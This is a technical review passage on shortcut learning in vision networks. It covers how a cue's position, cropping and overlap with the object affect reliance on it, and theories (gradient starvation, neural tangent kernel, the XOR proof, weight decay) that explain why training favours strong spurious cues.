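When a convolutional filter of width 5 slides along a row of pixels padded with two zeros at each end, three of its weights pass over the first pixel, four over the second and five over pixels further from the edges. In two dimensions, a corner pixel meets only 9 of the 25 weights. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) identifies zero padding as a key source of position information.

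In a deep network, the effect spreads inwards from layer to layer. Kayhan and van Gemert measured how far by placing small ImageNet photographs in the top left or bottom right of a black square and adding black borders of up to 512 pixels. A ResNet-18 could distinguish the two locations even when the border was 128 pixels wide. No pixel in a standard 224-pixel image is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so such a network can use position anywhere in the picture. Networks trained from scratch detected position furthest from the edge, followed by networks pretrained on ImageNet and then untrained ones.

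Convolutional networks also use position when other cues are available. In the tests by Eulig and colleagues, only the ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet relied on another cue when the task was to predict position.

### Three architectures compared

*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) compares how strongly different kinds of network rely on a position cue. Suhail and Sethi added a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels to every training image, in a different place for each class. The patch looked the same for all classes, so only its position indicated the label. They trained fully connected networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs), convolutional networks and vision transformers on each of four datasets: MNIST and SVHN (both of digits), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

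They tested every network on images with the patch in the place for the correct class and on images without a patch, using

accuracy difference = |accuracy with the patch − accuracy without it|

loss difference = |loss with the patch − loss without it|,

where the loss is cross-entropy, which also depends on how confident the network is. Accuracy with the patch was nearly perfect, and accuracy without it was much lower. On all four datasets, both differences were largest for the transformers, smaller for the MLPs and smallest for the convolutional networks.

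Positional encodings could explain the transformers' result. These are codes that a transformer adds to each patch of an image to mark its place. Without them, it would treat the patches as an unordered set. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) repeated the comparison with and without these encodings, in a paper with the same title. They report that transformers with the encodings relied most on the white patch, while those without them came much closer to the convolutional networks.

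The paper's abstract reverses the order in the results, naming transformers without positional encodings as the most reliant. The order in the results is more plausible, because a transformer without these encodings has little information to distinguish a white patch in one place from the same patch in another.

Longer training and higher learning rates, meaning larger adjustments to the weights at each step, also led to larger accuracy differences in all three architectures. The ranking therefore applies to networks trained with particular settings. Neither version put the patch in the location for a wrong class. Doing so would show how often the patch overrides the object, whereas removing the patch also makes the picture unlike anything in the training set.

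Convolutional networks did not show the same advantage in another experiment. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in every CIFAR-10 training image, with a fixed position and colour for each class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 15.6% accuracy on ordinary test images, compared with 94.0% after normal training. DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, fell from 94.1% to 11.5%, and two small vision transformers fell from 87.5% and 89.0% to about 18%. The pixel's colour could also differ between classes, so the convolutional networks did not have to rely on position alone, whereas they did with Suhail and Sethi's white patch.

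### Fixed and moving cues

A watermark that indicates one label can appear in the same corner each time or in a different place in each image. In both cases the cue is the mark itself, and the question is whether varying its position makes it harder to learn.

The location of a cue should affect how strongly a fully connected network learns it, because the network has to learn the cue separately in each place it appears. Yang and colleagues examined the weights of an MLP trained on handwritten digits, some of which had a small pattern in the top left corner. The weights on the pixels in that corner were small when no images had the pattern, and they grew as the number of marked images rose to 10, 100 and 2,000.

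Convolutional networks can learn a cue whose position varies between images. Hermann and colleagues placed coloured circles at random positions, and a ResNet-18 still relied on them. Yang and colleagues found that networks learned their patterns on CIFAR-10 even though training randomly shifted the images and the patterns with them. The shifts did not prevent the networks from learning the patterns, but they may still have had an effect, because no matching networks were trained without shifts. Each shift also moved the object and the pattern together, so their relative position stayed the same.

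Wu and colleagues compared fixed and moving cues more directly by varying their one-pixel cue. A pixel with a fixed position and random colours was a stronger cue than one with a fixed colour and varying positions, and fixing both made the strongest cue. Position therefore mattered more than colour for a single pixel, but this may not apply to larger marks. A photograph can easily contain other pixels of the same colour, whereas a seller's name is recognisable wherever it appears.

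*MiMu* (2025), a study of transformers that rely on several cues at once, added watermarks to ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. It varied the position of the watermarks, and also varied their font and size to make them more realistic. Models relied only weakly on these watermarks. This could be because the position changed, but it could equally be because the font or size did, since all three varied together.

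The three watermarks in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* differ in both shape and location. They are a horizontal stripe in a fixed place, a dotted line that appears in varying places, and a signature in the bottom right corner. If a model learns the stripe and the dotted line to different degrees, the cause could be their shape as well as their movement. The paper is meant to compare methods for removing watermarks from training data, so it needs varied watermarks rather than matched ones.

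Other experiments keep the cue in one place and vary how common it is. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) put a coloured square in the lower right corner of between 0% and 100% of the dog pictures in a training set, and trained a new network for each of 17 percentages. As the square became more common, the networks misclassified more pictures of ships that had the square, but they still recognised dogs without it until nearly all the training dogs had one. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) also used a fixed location, putting a line in the upper left corner of 30% of its training images. Such designs measure how much networks rely on a mark in the corner, but not whether its location made the mark a stronger or weaker cue.

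### Corner or centre

The best place for a cue depends partly on the pictures beneath it. Wu and colleagues chose the position and colour of each class's pixel by trying all 8,192 combinations of 1,024 positions and eight colours. They kept the combination with the highest score, which is, in simplified form,

score = average change in the pixel ÷ variance of that change,

calculated over all images of the class. The change should be large, and it should be about the same in every image.

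For example, suppose that one pixel is always dark, with brightness spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.3, while another can have any brightness from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Turning the dark pixel white changes it by 0.8 on average, with a variance of about 0.0033, which gives a score of 240. Turning the other pixel white changes it by 0.5 on average, with a variance of about 0.083, which gives a score of 6. A white pixel is therefore a much more consistent signal at the dark location. Similarly, a seller's watermark would be a more consistent signal on a part of the picture that is usually plain, such as a studio backdrop, than on a part that varies.

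Cropping can also make a cue's location matter. Many training procedures use a random part of each image, and many tests use only the central part. Suppose the images are 256 × 256 pixels and the crops are 224 × 224, so a crop can start at 33 positions in each direction. At least part of a 16 × 16 pixel mark in the top left corner remains only when the crop starts within the first 16 positions in both directions, which happens in (16 ÷ 33)² ≈ 24% of crops. A mark in the centre appears in every crop.

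The network would therefore receive the corner mark about a quarter as often as the central one, although both appear equally often in the stored images. The central crop used for testing starts 16 pixels from each edge, so it would remove the corner mark completely, and the test would not reveal any reliance on it. If a study reports where a watermark was in the original image but not how the image was cropped, readers can't tell how often the network received the cue.

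Random cropping does not remove the information in a cue's position either. In this example, it moves a mark by at most 32 pixels, which is not enough to take it from one side of the picture to the other.

### Overlap with the object

A mark in the centre of a photograph usually covers part of the object. This overlap could increase the model's reliance on the mark by hiding the core feature. It could also reduce reliance, because the object behind the mark varies from picture to picture, which makes the mark harder to detect.

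A network can learn a cue that overlaps the object. Yang and colleagues placed a pattern resembling a 1, the core feature of another class, over the digit in a few images of 0. Networks still learned to associate the pattern with 0. The watermark in ImageNet's carton images also runs across the centre. Neither case includes the same mark placed beside the object for comparison, so neither can be used to measure the effect of overlap.

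Overlap also interferes with recognition when a network has learned nothing about the mark. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How does Watermarking Affect Visual Language Models in Document Understanding?*, measured this in four vision-language models that answer multiple-choice questions about documents. They added black, half-transparent watermarks to pictures of text, charts and tables, and calculated

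performance drop = (accuracy without the watermark − accuracy with it) ÷ accuracy without it.

The watermark was in the centre, in the top left corner, or spread over five fixed places with the same total area. The table gives the average drop for the four models.

| Documents | Centre | Five places | Top left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 13% | 12% | 7% |
| Charts, one correct answer | 4% | 10% | 7% |
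| Charts, several correct answers | 14% | 22% | 15% |
| Tables | 13% | 14% | 6% |

The scattered watermark reduced performance the most in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and document type, counting one tie. The largest drop was 36%, but one model, Qwen2.5-VL, never lost more than 7%. Watermarks that caused errors were often near the part of the document that contained the answer.

Covering the answer explained only part of the drop in accuracy. The word "MARK" reduced accuracy by 14% on average, while a plain rectangle in the same place reduced it by 9%. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the meaning the text adds to the document.

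The watermark was not associated with any answer in training, so these results measure interference at test time, not reliance on a learned cue. Because the interference depends on where the watermark is, experiments on shortcut learning need a separate baseline for each location, measured on a comparison network trained without the watermark.

### Moving the object instead of the cue

The most detailed figures on location come from an experiment in which the cue is the background and the object moves. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) made the dataset Hard-Spurious-ImageNet from ImageNet photographs. They cut out the rectangle around each object, filled the hole with generated scenery, and pasted the object back at a width of 56, 84 or 112 pixels in a 224-pixel image, so that it covers 6%, 14% or 25% of the picture.

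They placed each object in the centre or the top right corner, on either its own background or a random background from another photograph. This gives four groups for each size. The table shows accuracy for ConvNeXt-Base, a recent convolutional network, and for two versions of ResNet-50. One version was trained without data augmentation (random changes to the training images), and the other was trained with a strong mixture of augmentations, including erasing parts of images and blending images together.

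| Network | Object width | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 56 | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| | 84 | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| | 112 | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| ResNet-50, no augmentation | 56 | 38.6% | 32.5% | 8.7% | 7.0% |
| | 84 | 56.5% | 52.5% | 28.4% | 27.4% |
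| | 112 | 65.9% | 64.2% | 46.6% | 46.6% |
| ResNet-50, augmentation | 56 | 49.1% | 38.5% | 13.2% | 4.5% |
| | 84 | 65.7% | 58.5% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| | 112 | 72.9% | 68.2% | 45.1% | 36.4% |

Size had a much larger effect than location. For ConvNeXt-Base on random backgrounds, enlarging a central object from 56 to 112 pixels raised accuracy by 47 points, while moving the 56-pixel object to the corner lowered it by 5.

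Fatima and colleagues conclude that models rely more on the background when the object is small and far from the centre. Their figures support this clearly for size but less clearly for location, because moving the object to the corner also lowered accuracy on its own background. That loss cannot come from a misleading background. A better comparison is the share of correct answers that a network loses when the background changes:

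share lost = (accuracy on own background − accuracy on random background) ÷ accuracy on own background.

With the smallest objects, the ResNet-50 without augmentation lost 77% of its correct answers when the object was in the centre and 78% when it was in the corner, so location made almost no difference for this model. ConvNeXt-Base lost 66% in the centre and 70% in the corner. The ResNet-50 with augmentation lost 73% in the centre and 88% in the corner. Augmentation had raised its accuracy on central objects of this size but lowered it on corner objects with random backgrounds.

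Location had a larger effect when the backgrounds were more misleading. In a second version of the dataset, Fatima and colleagues pasted nine breeds of dog and a turtle onto scenery from classes such as "volleyball" and "bobsled", which ConvNeXt-Base often recognised from the scenery alone. With 112-pixel objects on this scenery, the model's accuracy was 45.4% when the object was in the centre and 17.0% when it was in the corner. With the same objects on their own backgrounds, accuracy was 83.2% in the centre and 79.8% in the corner. But CoAtNet, which combines convolution with a transformer, did slightly better on the misleading scenery when the object was in the corner (23.0%) than when it was in the centre (18.2%).

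Natural photographs show a similar but weak pattern. Fatima and colleagues removed the objects from ImageNet's validation images and found that ConvNeXt-Base recognised the class from the background more often when the class's objects are usually small and off-centre. *Hard ImageNet* reports that models rely more on spurious features in its images than in a comparison set where objects are larger and more central. In both studies, object size and location vary together, and the classes also differ in other ways.

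None of this directly shows how a cue's own location affects how strongly a network learns it, because the background surrounds the object in every group and the objects were moved only after training. However, when an object moves to the corner, the background fills the centre of the picture, where ImageNet photographs usually show the object. The results for ConvNeXt-Base therefore suggest that a cue in the centre might influence such a network more than the same cue at the edge. But the object's unfamiliar position could also explain these results, which cover only one corner.

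Fatima and colleagues also tested whether further training helps. They divided the 12 combinations of size, place and background into easy, medium and hard groups by how accurately pretrained networks classified them. The hard groups were the 56- and 84-pixel objects on random backgrounds. For each class, the new training set had 320 images from the easy groups and 80 from the medium and hard groups. They compared ordinary training with Just Train Twice and with Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on equal numbers of images from every group.

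| ResNet-50 | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 65.4% | 48.5% | 16.5% | 43.5% |
| Ordinary training | 74.8% | 66.7% | 57.6% | 65.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 60.9% | 53.1% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 72.5% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 66.0% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on the new images. Deep Feature Reweighting added about two points on the hard groups and lost about as much on the easy ones. Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training on every group. With another network, ConvNeXt-tiny, Deep Feature Reweighting scored 61.7% on the hard groups, compared with 63.5% for ordinary training.

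Training on equal numbers of images from all 12 combinations almost removed the effect of location. For every size and background, the ResNet-50's accuracy on corner objects was within 1.5 percentage points of its accuracy on central ones. Size still had an effect, though a smaller one. Accuracy on central objects with random backgrounds was 54.6% at 56 pixels and 75.3% at 112. The lower accuracy on corner objects therefore came largely from how rarely the original training images showed objects in the corner, not from a fixed limit of the network.

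## Why training favours some cues, and how the model changes the effect

Networks learn by gradient descent. Training summarises the network's errors in a number called the loss, calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A strong, easily read cue gains an advantage in the first few steps, which slows the learning of the core feature.

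### How a strong cue lowers the loss first

A model with only two weights is enough to illustrate this. Suppose the cue has a value of +3 or −3 and the core feature a value of +1 or −1, where the sign indicates the label. The core feature always has the right sign, while the cue has it in 95% of the images. The model multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results. Both weights start at 0, so the model begins by giving each label a probability of 0.5. With cross-entropy loss, each step changes a weight by

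change = learning rate × average of (error × feature value × correct label),

where the correct label is +1 or −1 and the error is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label.

At the start, the error is 0.5 for every image, so the average is 0.5 × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35 for the cue and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the core feature. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.135 and 0.05. The cue's larger value then counts a second time, because the model multiplies it by the new weight. The cue moves the output by 3 × 0.135 = 0.405, and the core feature moves it by only 0.05. After one step, the cue has about eight times as much influence as the core feature, although it is less predictive.

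Further steps reduce the error on the 95% of images where the cue matches the label and increase it on the exceptions. If the model used only the cue, the cue's weight would stop growing once the model gave the correct label a probability of 0.95 on the matching images and 0.05 on the exceptions. The two groups would then push the weight equally hard in opposite directions (0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05 × 0.95). Both groups would still push the core feature's weight upwards, but the average push would be 0.095, compared with 0.5 at the start. The model would therefore learn the core feature at about a fifth of the original speed, and half of the remaining push would come from the 5% that are exceptions.

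If the cue matches the label in every training image, the model can use it to drive the error on every image towards zero, which leaves almost no gradient for learning the core feature. Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) called this gradient starvation. Hermann and colleagues point out that the theory's measure of feature strength combines predictivity and availability, which they wanted to separate.

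### The neural tangent kernel

A training step on one image also changes the network's output for other images. The neural tangent kernel measures how much, with one number for each pair of images. To calculate it, one multiplies the rate at which each weight changes the output for the first image by the rate at which it changes the output for the second, then adds up the products over all the weights. The number is large for two photographs of birds in front of lakes if the same weights affect both outputs in the same direction. A step that makes the network more confident of "waterbird" for one photograph then does the same for the other.

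The kernel usually changes during training. In an extremely wide network, however, each weight moves so little that the kernel stays almost constant, and researchers can then solve the equations of training exactly. The solution divides the network's output into separate patterns called eigenfunctions. One pattern might be positive for every lake photograph and negative for every forest photograph. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which determines how quickly the network learns it. With squared error as the loss,

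remaining error = initial error × e^(−learning rate × eigenvalue × time).

If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, the second still has 74% of its initial error when the first has 5% left.

### The trade-off between predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues used this kernel to compare two kinds of network with one hidden layer. A linear network only computes weighted sums of its inputs, while a ReLU network also sets every negative value in its hidden layer to zero. For each kernel, they worked out the function it learns from their two-feature data and calculated how sensitive that function was to making one feature slightly more available.

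They proved that the linear network is equally sensitive to both features, so it has no availability bias. Its kernel has only one eigenfunction with a positive eigenvalue, and changing a feature's availability multiplies the whole output by a constant. This follows almost directly from their test setup, which keeps the original eigenfunction while rescaling the features. A simpler reason to expect the result is that if a feature triples in size, a linear model can produce the same output with a third of the weight. When neither feature predicts the label perfectly, there is one best set of decisions, and a linear model reaches it at any availability if training lasts long enough. Amplifying a feature therefore changes how fast a linear model learns it, as in the two-weight example, but not the final result.

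The approximate ReLU kernel has two eigenfunctions, and changing the availability of a feature changes the balance between them. Hermann and colleagues derived this rule for the direction of the bias:

direction = sign of (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂).

Here *a* is the availability of each feature (the amplification factor α in the experiments), and μ is the distance that determines its predictivity. The network favours the more available feature when the result is positive and the less available one when it is negative.

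Suppose the cue has a μ of 0.5, which makes it right 69% of the time, and the core feature has a μ of 1, which makes it right 84% of the time. The core feature's availability is 1.

| Cue's availability | (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂) | Favoured feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.06 − 1) × (−0.5) = 0.47 | Core feature, which is more available |
| 1.5 | (0.56 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.22 | Core feature, although it is less available |
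| 2 | (1 − 1) × 1 = 0 | Neither |
| 3 | (2.25 − 1) × 2 = 2.5 | Cue |

The network favours the cue once the cue is more than twice as available as the core feature. In general, it favours whichever feature has the larger product of availability and μ. When two features are equally predictive, it favours the more available one, which fits the experiment with the enlarged circle. With the predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90 that the researchers used elsewhere, the network favours the less predictive feature once that feature is only about 1.24 times as available as the other.

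The rule gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The two sensitivities differ only in the ninth derivative, a very fine measure of how the function responds to a change in availability, so the result could be positive even when the preference is negligible. The 2.5 in the table does not measure reliance either.

The proof also assumes a very wide network with one hidden layer, approximates the ReLU kernel with a quadratic curve, and requires each feature to vary little compared with its average size. The example above breaks the last assumption, since a feature that is right only 69% of the time has a spread twice its μ. The rule also can't be applied to the original Waterbirds data. The bird's predictivity there is 1, so μ would be infinite and the rule would predict that the network favours the bird at any availability, but networks often follow the background.

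### Common cues as fast-learned patterns

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dropped the assumption of small variation, which they consider risky because images in real datasets are widely scattered. They studied linear networks trained on data that form clusters, such as a large cluster of images with the cue and a small one without it. If the centres of the clusters lie at right angles to each other, then

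eigenvalue = V + π × m²

size of the weight after training = π × m ÷ (V + π × m²),

where π is the cluster's share of the training data, *m* is the distance of its centre from zero, and V is the average variance within the clusters. The table works this out for a cluster with 90% of the images and one with 10%, both with *m* = 1.

| | Little variation (V = 0.01) | More variation (V = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
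| Eigenvalue, large cluster | 0.91 | 1.40 |
| Eigenvalue, small cluster | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Final weight, large cluster | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Final weight, small cluster | 0.91 | 0.17 |

The network learns the pattern of the large cluster faster at both levels of image variation. At the lower level, the two patterns end up with almost equal weights, so the early advantage disappears. At the higher level, the large cluster's pattern ends up with almost four times the weight of the other, so a network can keep relying on a common cue after training.

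Lim and colleagues checked this on networks with ReLU units by mapping the pixels that matter to each eigenfunction. In one test, a 3-by-3-pixel patch appeared in the corner of 95% of the handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and 5% of the rest. The eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues relied mainly on the patch, and in Waterbirds they relied mainly on the background. A nine-pixel cue that is common and always looks the same can therefore be among the first things a network learns.

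Another explanation for shortcut learning is that training keeps increasing the margin (how far the output lies on the correct side of the decision boundary), and a spurious cue makes this easy. Lim and colleagues showed that a cue can still dominate the model's decisions when training penalises large margins, so margin growth cannot be the only cause.

Lim and colleagues' linear networks favour the cue, whereas those of Hermann and colleagues do not. This difference arises because Lim and colleagues enlarge the cluster of images that contain the cue, which usually also makes the cue more predictive, while Hermann and colleagues amplify a feature without changing its predictivity. The preference that Lim and colleagues found is therefore partly an effect of predictivity.

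Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, used the same kernel to work out when a network learns the cue before the core feature. Their condition is

cue strength × (2 × share of images where the cue matches the label − 1) > core strength.

If the cue matches the label in 95% of images, it needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. At 75% it must be twice as strong, and at 60% five times as strong. This condition applies only to the early part of training. The paper deliberately leaves "strength" undefined, so it does not specify how many pixels or how much opacity would make a cue twice as strong. Fazla and Hashemi also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and regularly recorded its output for the bird alone and for the background alone. The output for the background settled much sooner than the output for the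 bird.

### A simple cue and a core feature that needs two inputs

A fixed kernel leaves out an important part of learning, because real networks develop new features as they train. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, avoided this simplification by analysing a ReLU network with one hidden layer as it learned by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random batch of examples at each step.

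Each example in the data is a list of values that are either +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two values, +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same, so neither value predicts the label on its own. The cue is the third value, which equals the label in all but a small share of examples.

At the start, some hidden neurons respond to the cue in a way that helps the prediction, and others in a way that harms it. Within a few steps, all of them respond in a way that helps, and the weights on the cue then grow exponentially. The weights on the core feature grow at a similar rate but from a much smaller initial push, because neither of the first two values helps much until the network combines them. Soon the network predicts almost entirely from the cue. The loss is then small on most examples, which slows the growth of the cue's weights and almost stops that of the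 core feature's.

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that this can continue as long as a network would need to learn XOR without the cue. As the lists get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and 0% on the exceptions. The proof applies only to extremely reliable cues, because it requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the lists grow.

In simulations with a larger, constant share of exceptions, networks eventually learned XOR. The exceptions stop the cue's weights from growing, as in the two-weight example, and the core feature can then catch up. For a single idealised neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar derived

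catch-up time = log(√g ÷ *w*) ÷ (2*q*(1 − *q*)*g*), with *g* = log((1 − *q*) ÷ *q*),

where *q* is the share of exceptions and *w* is the size of the core feature's weight when the cue's weight stops growing. The table uses *w* = 0.01 and counts time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Share of exceptions | Push on the core feature, compared with the start | Catch-up time |
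|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 13 |
| 5% | 19% | 18 |
| 1% | 4% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 404 |

Reducing the exceptions from 10% to 5% makes little difference, but reducing them from 1% to 0.1% makes the network take almost seven times as long. This could help explain why a few exceptions were enough for the ResNet-18 of Eulig and colleagues to learn shape instead of hue. But the formula assumes a constant supply of new examples. With a fixed training set, a network can also reduce its loss by memorising the exceptions, without learning the core feature.

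The networks that learned XOR still retained the cue. Some neurons had large weights on the core feature and others on the cue, as Qiu and colleagues also found with parity functions.

### Weight decay and the size of the weights

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, argue that it can make a network abandon a shortcut. In their theory, a network that uses the shortcut has a larger norm (the sum of its squared weights) than one that uses the core feature. Weight decay then moves the network gradually from one solution to the other, in a time proportional to

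log(norm with the shortcut ÷ norm with the core feature) ÷ (learning rate × weight decay).

Halving the weight decay should double the time the network takes to drop the shortcut. If weight decay is too weak, the network should keep the shortcut until training ends, and if it is too strong, the network should learn very little.

To test this, they put a coloured border around CIFAR-10 images, with a different colour for each of the ten classes, and measured accuracy on images without borders. A small convolutional network trained with a weight decay of 0.1 gave these results.

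| Images whose border matches the class | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

The last figure is what guessing would give. Reliance on the cue again rises steeply as the exceptions disappear, which fits both this theory and LaBonte and Muthukumar's.

The tests of weight decay itself are less favourable to the theory. With borders that matched 95% of the time, the small network reached 58% to 69% accuracy with weak weight decay, 55% to 58% with intermediate values, and 26% to 44% with strong ones. Accuracy was therefore highest with weak weight decay, where the theory predicts that the shortcut persists. The predicted relation between weight decay and time also did not hold on these images. A ResNet-18 behaved as predicted, with accuracies of 73.9%, 78.1% and 74.7% as weight decay rose from 0.01 to 0.1 and 1.0. However, the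 comparison of architectures used only one random starting point.

A smaller norm also did not always mean less reliance on the border. The ResNet-18 normalised its internal values across each batch of images. A version that normalised them within each image lost almost the same share of its norm (67% compared with 66%) but reached only 50.5% accuracy. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 9% at every level of weight decay. Sagawa and colleagues had found that a much stronger penalty on large weights sharply lowered worst-group accuracy.

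The theory also has an internal problem: its main theorem requires the shortcut to have the larger norm, but Truong and Truong's argument that networks find the shortcut first gives it the smaller norm. The border experiments are useful evidence about predictivity, but they do not show that the norm explains when networks stop relying on a shortcut.

### The loss landscape

Scimeca and colleagues studied the solutions a network could reach, rather than how gradient descent leads it to use a cue. We can think of each possible setting of the network's weights as a point on a landscape, with the loss as its height. When several cues predict the label perfectly, the landscape has many low points, including some where the network uses colour and others where it uses shape.

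Scimeca and colleagues compared the cues by first training a ResNet-20 to use one of them in their DSprites images. They then shifted the network's weights by a random amount and retrained it on images in which all the cues agreed. If the network returned to the same cue even after a large shift, that cue had a wide "basin of attraction".

Colour had the widest basin. Networks that had used colour returned to it after large shifts, while networks that had used another cue increasingly switched to colour as the shifts grew. Shape had the next widest basin, followed by scale and then orientation. The networks relied on the cues in nearly the same order, but they relied on scale more than shape, so basin width doesn't fully explain the preference. The loss also rose more gently around the solutions that used colour.

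Scimeca and colleagues also connected pairs of solutions by a path along which the loss stayed near zero. On the path from the colour solution to the orientation solution, the network kept using colour until close to the orientation end. They conclude that far more settings of the weights produce a network that uses colour than one that uses orientation.

Their explanation is that simple functions take up more of the landscape. Earlier theoretical work gives an upper limit on the probability that random weights produce a function *f*:

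probability of *f* ≤ 2^(−*c* × complexity of *f* + *d*), approximately,

where *c* and *d* are constants. If *c* were 1, each extra bit of complexity would halve the limit. However, nobody can calculate this kind of complexity exactly. Scimeca and colleagues used the number of weights needed to learn each cue as a substitute, so colour's larger pixel count remains a possible explanation.

### Which cue properties the theories cover

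The theories apply best to size and opacity. A larger or more opaque mark changes the image more, which corresponds to a larger *a* in Hermann and colleagues' rule and a larger *m* in Lim and colleagues' formula. Neither paper calculates these quantities from pixels, although the length *a*√*n* is a natural choice for a fixed pattern.

These explanations only partly cover complexity. The XOR proof compares one simple cue with one slightly more complex core feature, and the loss-landscape account gives only an upper limit. Hermann and colleagues' kernel theorems do not include nesting.

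The theories account for colour only through its effect on other quantities. A colour with more contrast gives a mark a larger *a*, but no term distinguishes two hues with the same contrast. A cue whose shade varies would add to V in Lim and colleagues' formula, but V is an average over all the clusters, so it cannot show the effect of varying only one cue.

Location has no effect in these theories. The kernels of Hermann and colleagues depend only on the dot products between images, which stay the same if the pixels of every image are rearranged in the same way. Moving a watermark and the part of the image beneath it from the corner to the centre would therefore change nothing. Convolutional networks and transformers are sensitive to such a change, so these theories do not cover the experiments on position and cropping.

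### Depth, nonlinearity and pretraining

The kernel theorems compare networks with one hidden layer, but Hermann and colleagues also trained deeper ones on their artificial data. They gave the cue a predictivity of 0.85, against 0.90 for the core feature, and amplified it 64 times as much as the core feature. Shortcut bias increased with the number of layers. In a separate test with equally predictive features, networks with two hidden layers had a larger bias when they used a nonlinear activation function (ReLU or tanh) than when they were linear. The theorems help to explain this effect of nonlinearity, but not the effect of depth, because they don't cover adding layers.

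These networks were fully connected and trained on artificial data, so deeper image classifiers may not always rely more on the background. In WINDMILL, for example, larger networks relied less on the cue.

Pretraining gives a network features that it would otherwise have to learn from the new images. Qiu and colleagues found that pretraining almost removed the effect of a cue's difficulty, and Hermann and colleagues found that it reduced but did not eliminate reliance on backgrounds. It offers much less protection against a cue that always predicts the correct class. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) blended a texture into each CIFAR-10 image, using one texture per class. They kept several pretrained networks fixed and trained only a simple classifier on the networks' outputs, with raw pixels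 as a further comparison.

When the texture matched the class in 10% of training images, the rate expected by chance, the classifiers identified the object in 56.9% of test images with a conflicting texture. Accuracy fell to 44.9% when the texture matched in 75% of training images and to 11.4% when it always matched. In that last case, the classifiers followed the texture in 85.5% of test images. The order of the results was the same at texture opacities from 0.15 to 0.50. The pretrained networks contained enough information to recognise the objects, but when the texture always matched, training did little to make the new classifier use it.

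Researchers can also induce reliance on a cue in a large vision-language model by training a small part of it. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, did this with OpenFlamingo, a model that produces text from images and text. They made eight pairs of opposite features:

- red and green
- left and right
- top and bottom
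- one object and many
- horizontal and vertical
- square and circle
- empty and filled
- striped and solid

For each pair, they trained one block of the model on 400 simple images labelled "positive" or "negative", at five levels of correlation between feature and label. On balanced test images, they measured

effect = average probability of "positive" with the feature − average probability without it.

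This study covers colour, shape and position in one model, but it does not show which cue is strongest, because the features differ in their number of pixels and the study was designed to test a method that estimates a feature's effect from the model's internal values. The estimates correlated above 0.6 with the measured effect for six of the pairs, but showed no significant positive correlation for left and right or for top and bottom. The method therefore failed on position, but the model may still have used position.

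Janizek and colleagues also found that a prompt can change a model's reliance on a cue without any training. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious patch of skin with purple ink before a biopsy. Purple dots on generated pictures of skin made OpenFlamingo more likely to answer "malignant". When the prompt included labelled example photographs, the dots kept this effect only on darker skin.

### Early exposure and forgetting

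If a network relies on a strong cue because it learns that cue first, one remedy might be to start training on images in which the cue is unreliable. Park and colleagues tested this by training complete networks on their CIFAR-10 images in two stages. They varied the texture's reliability in the first stage and made it a strong cue for every network in the second. The table gives results on test images with a conflicting texture, averaged over a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18.

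| Texture matches the class in the first stage | Correct object, after first stage | Follows texture, after first stage | Correct object, after one more epoch | Follows texture, after one more epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 99.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The networks relied on the texture less at first when it was unreliable, but one epoch (one pass through the training images) in the second stage of training removed most of that benefit. After 48 epochs, every network followed the texture in all the test images.

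The benefit lasted longer in an easier task with handwritten digits. After one epoch with the strong cue, a small convolutional network identified 63.3% of digits with a conflicting texture if the texture had matched the label in 25% of the earlier images, compared with 12.5% if it had matched in 75%. Lowering the quality of the early images did not help when the texture still predicted the label, because a network can detect a texture in a degraded image.

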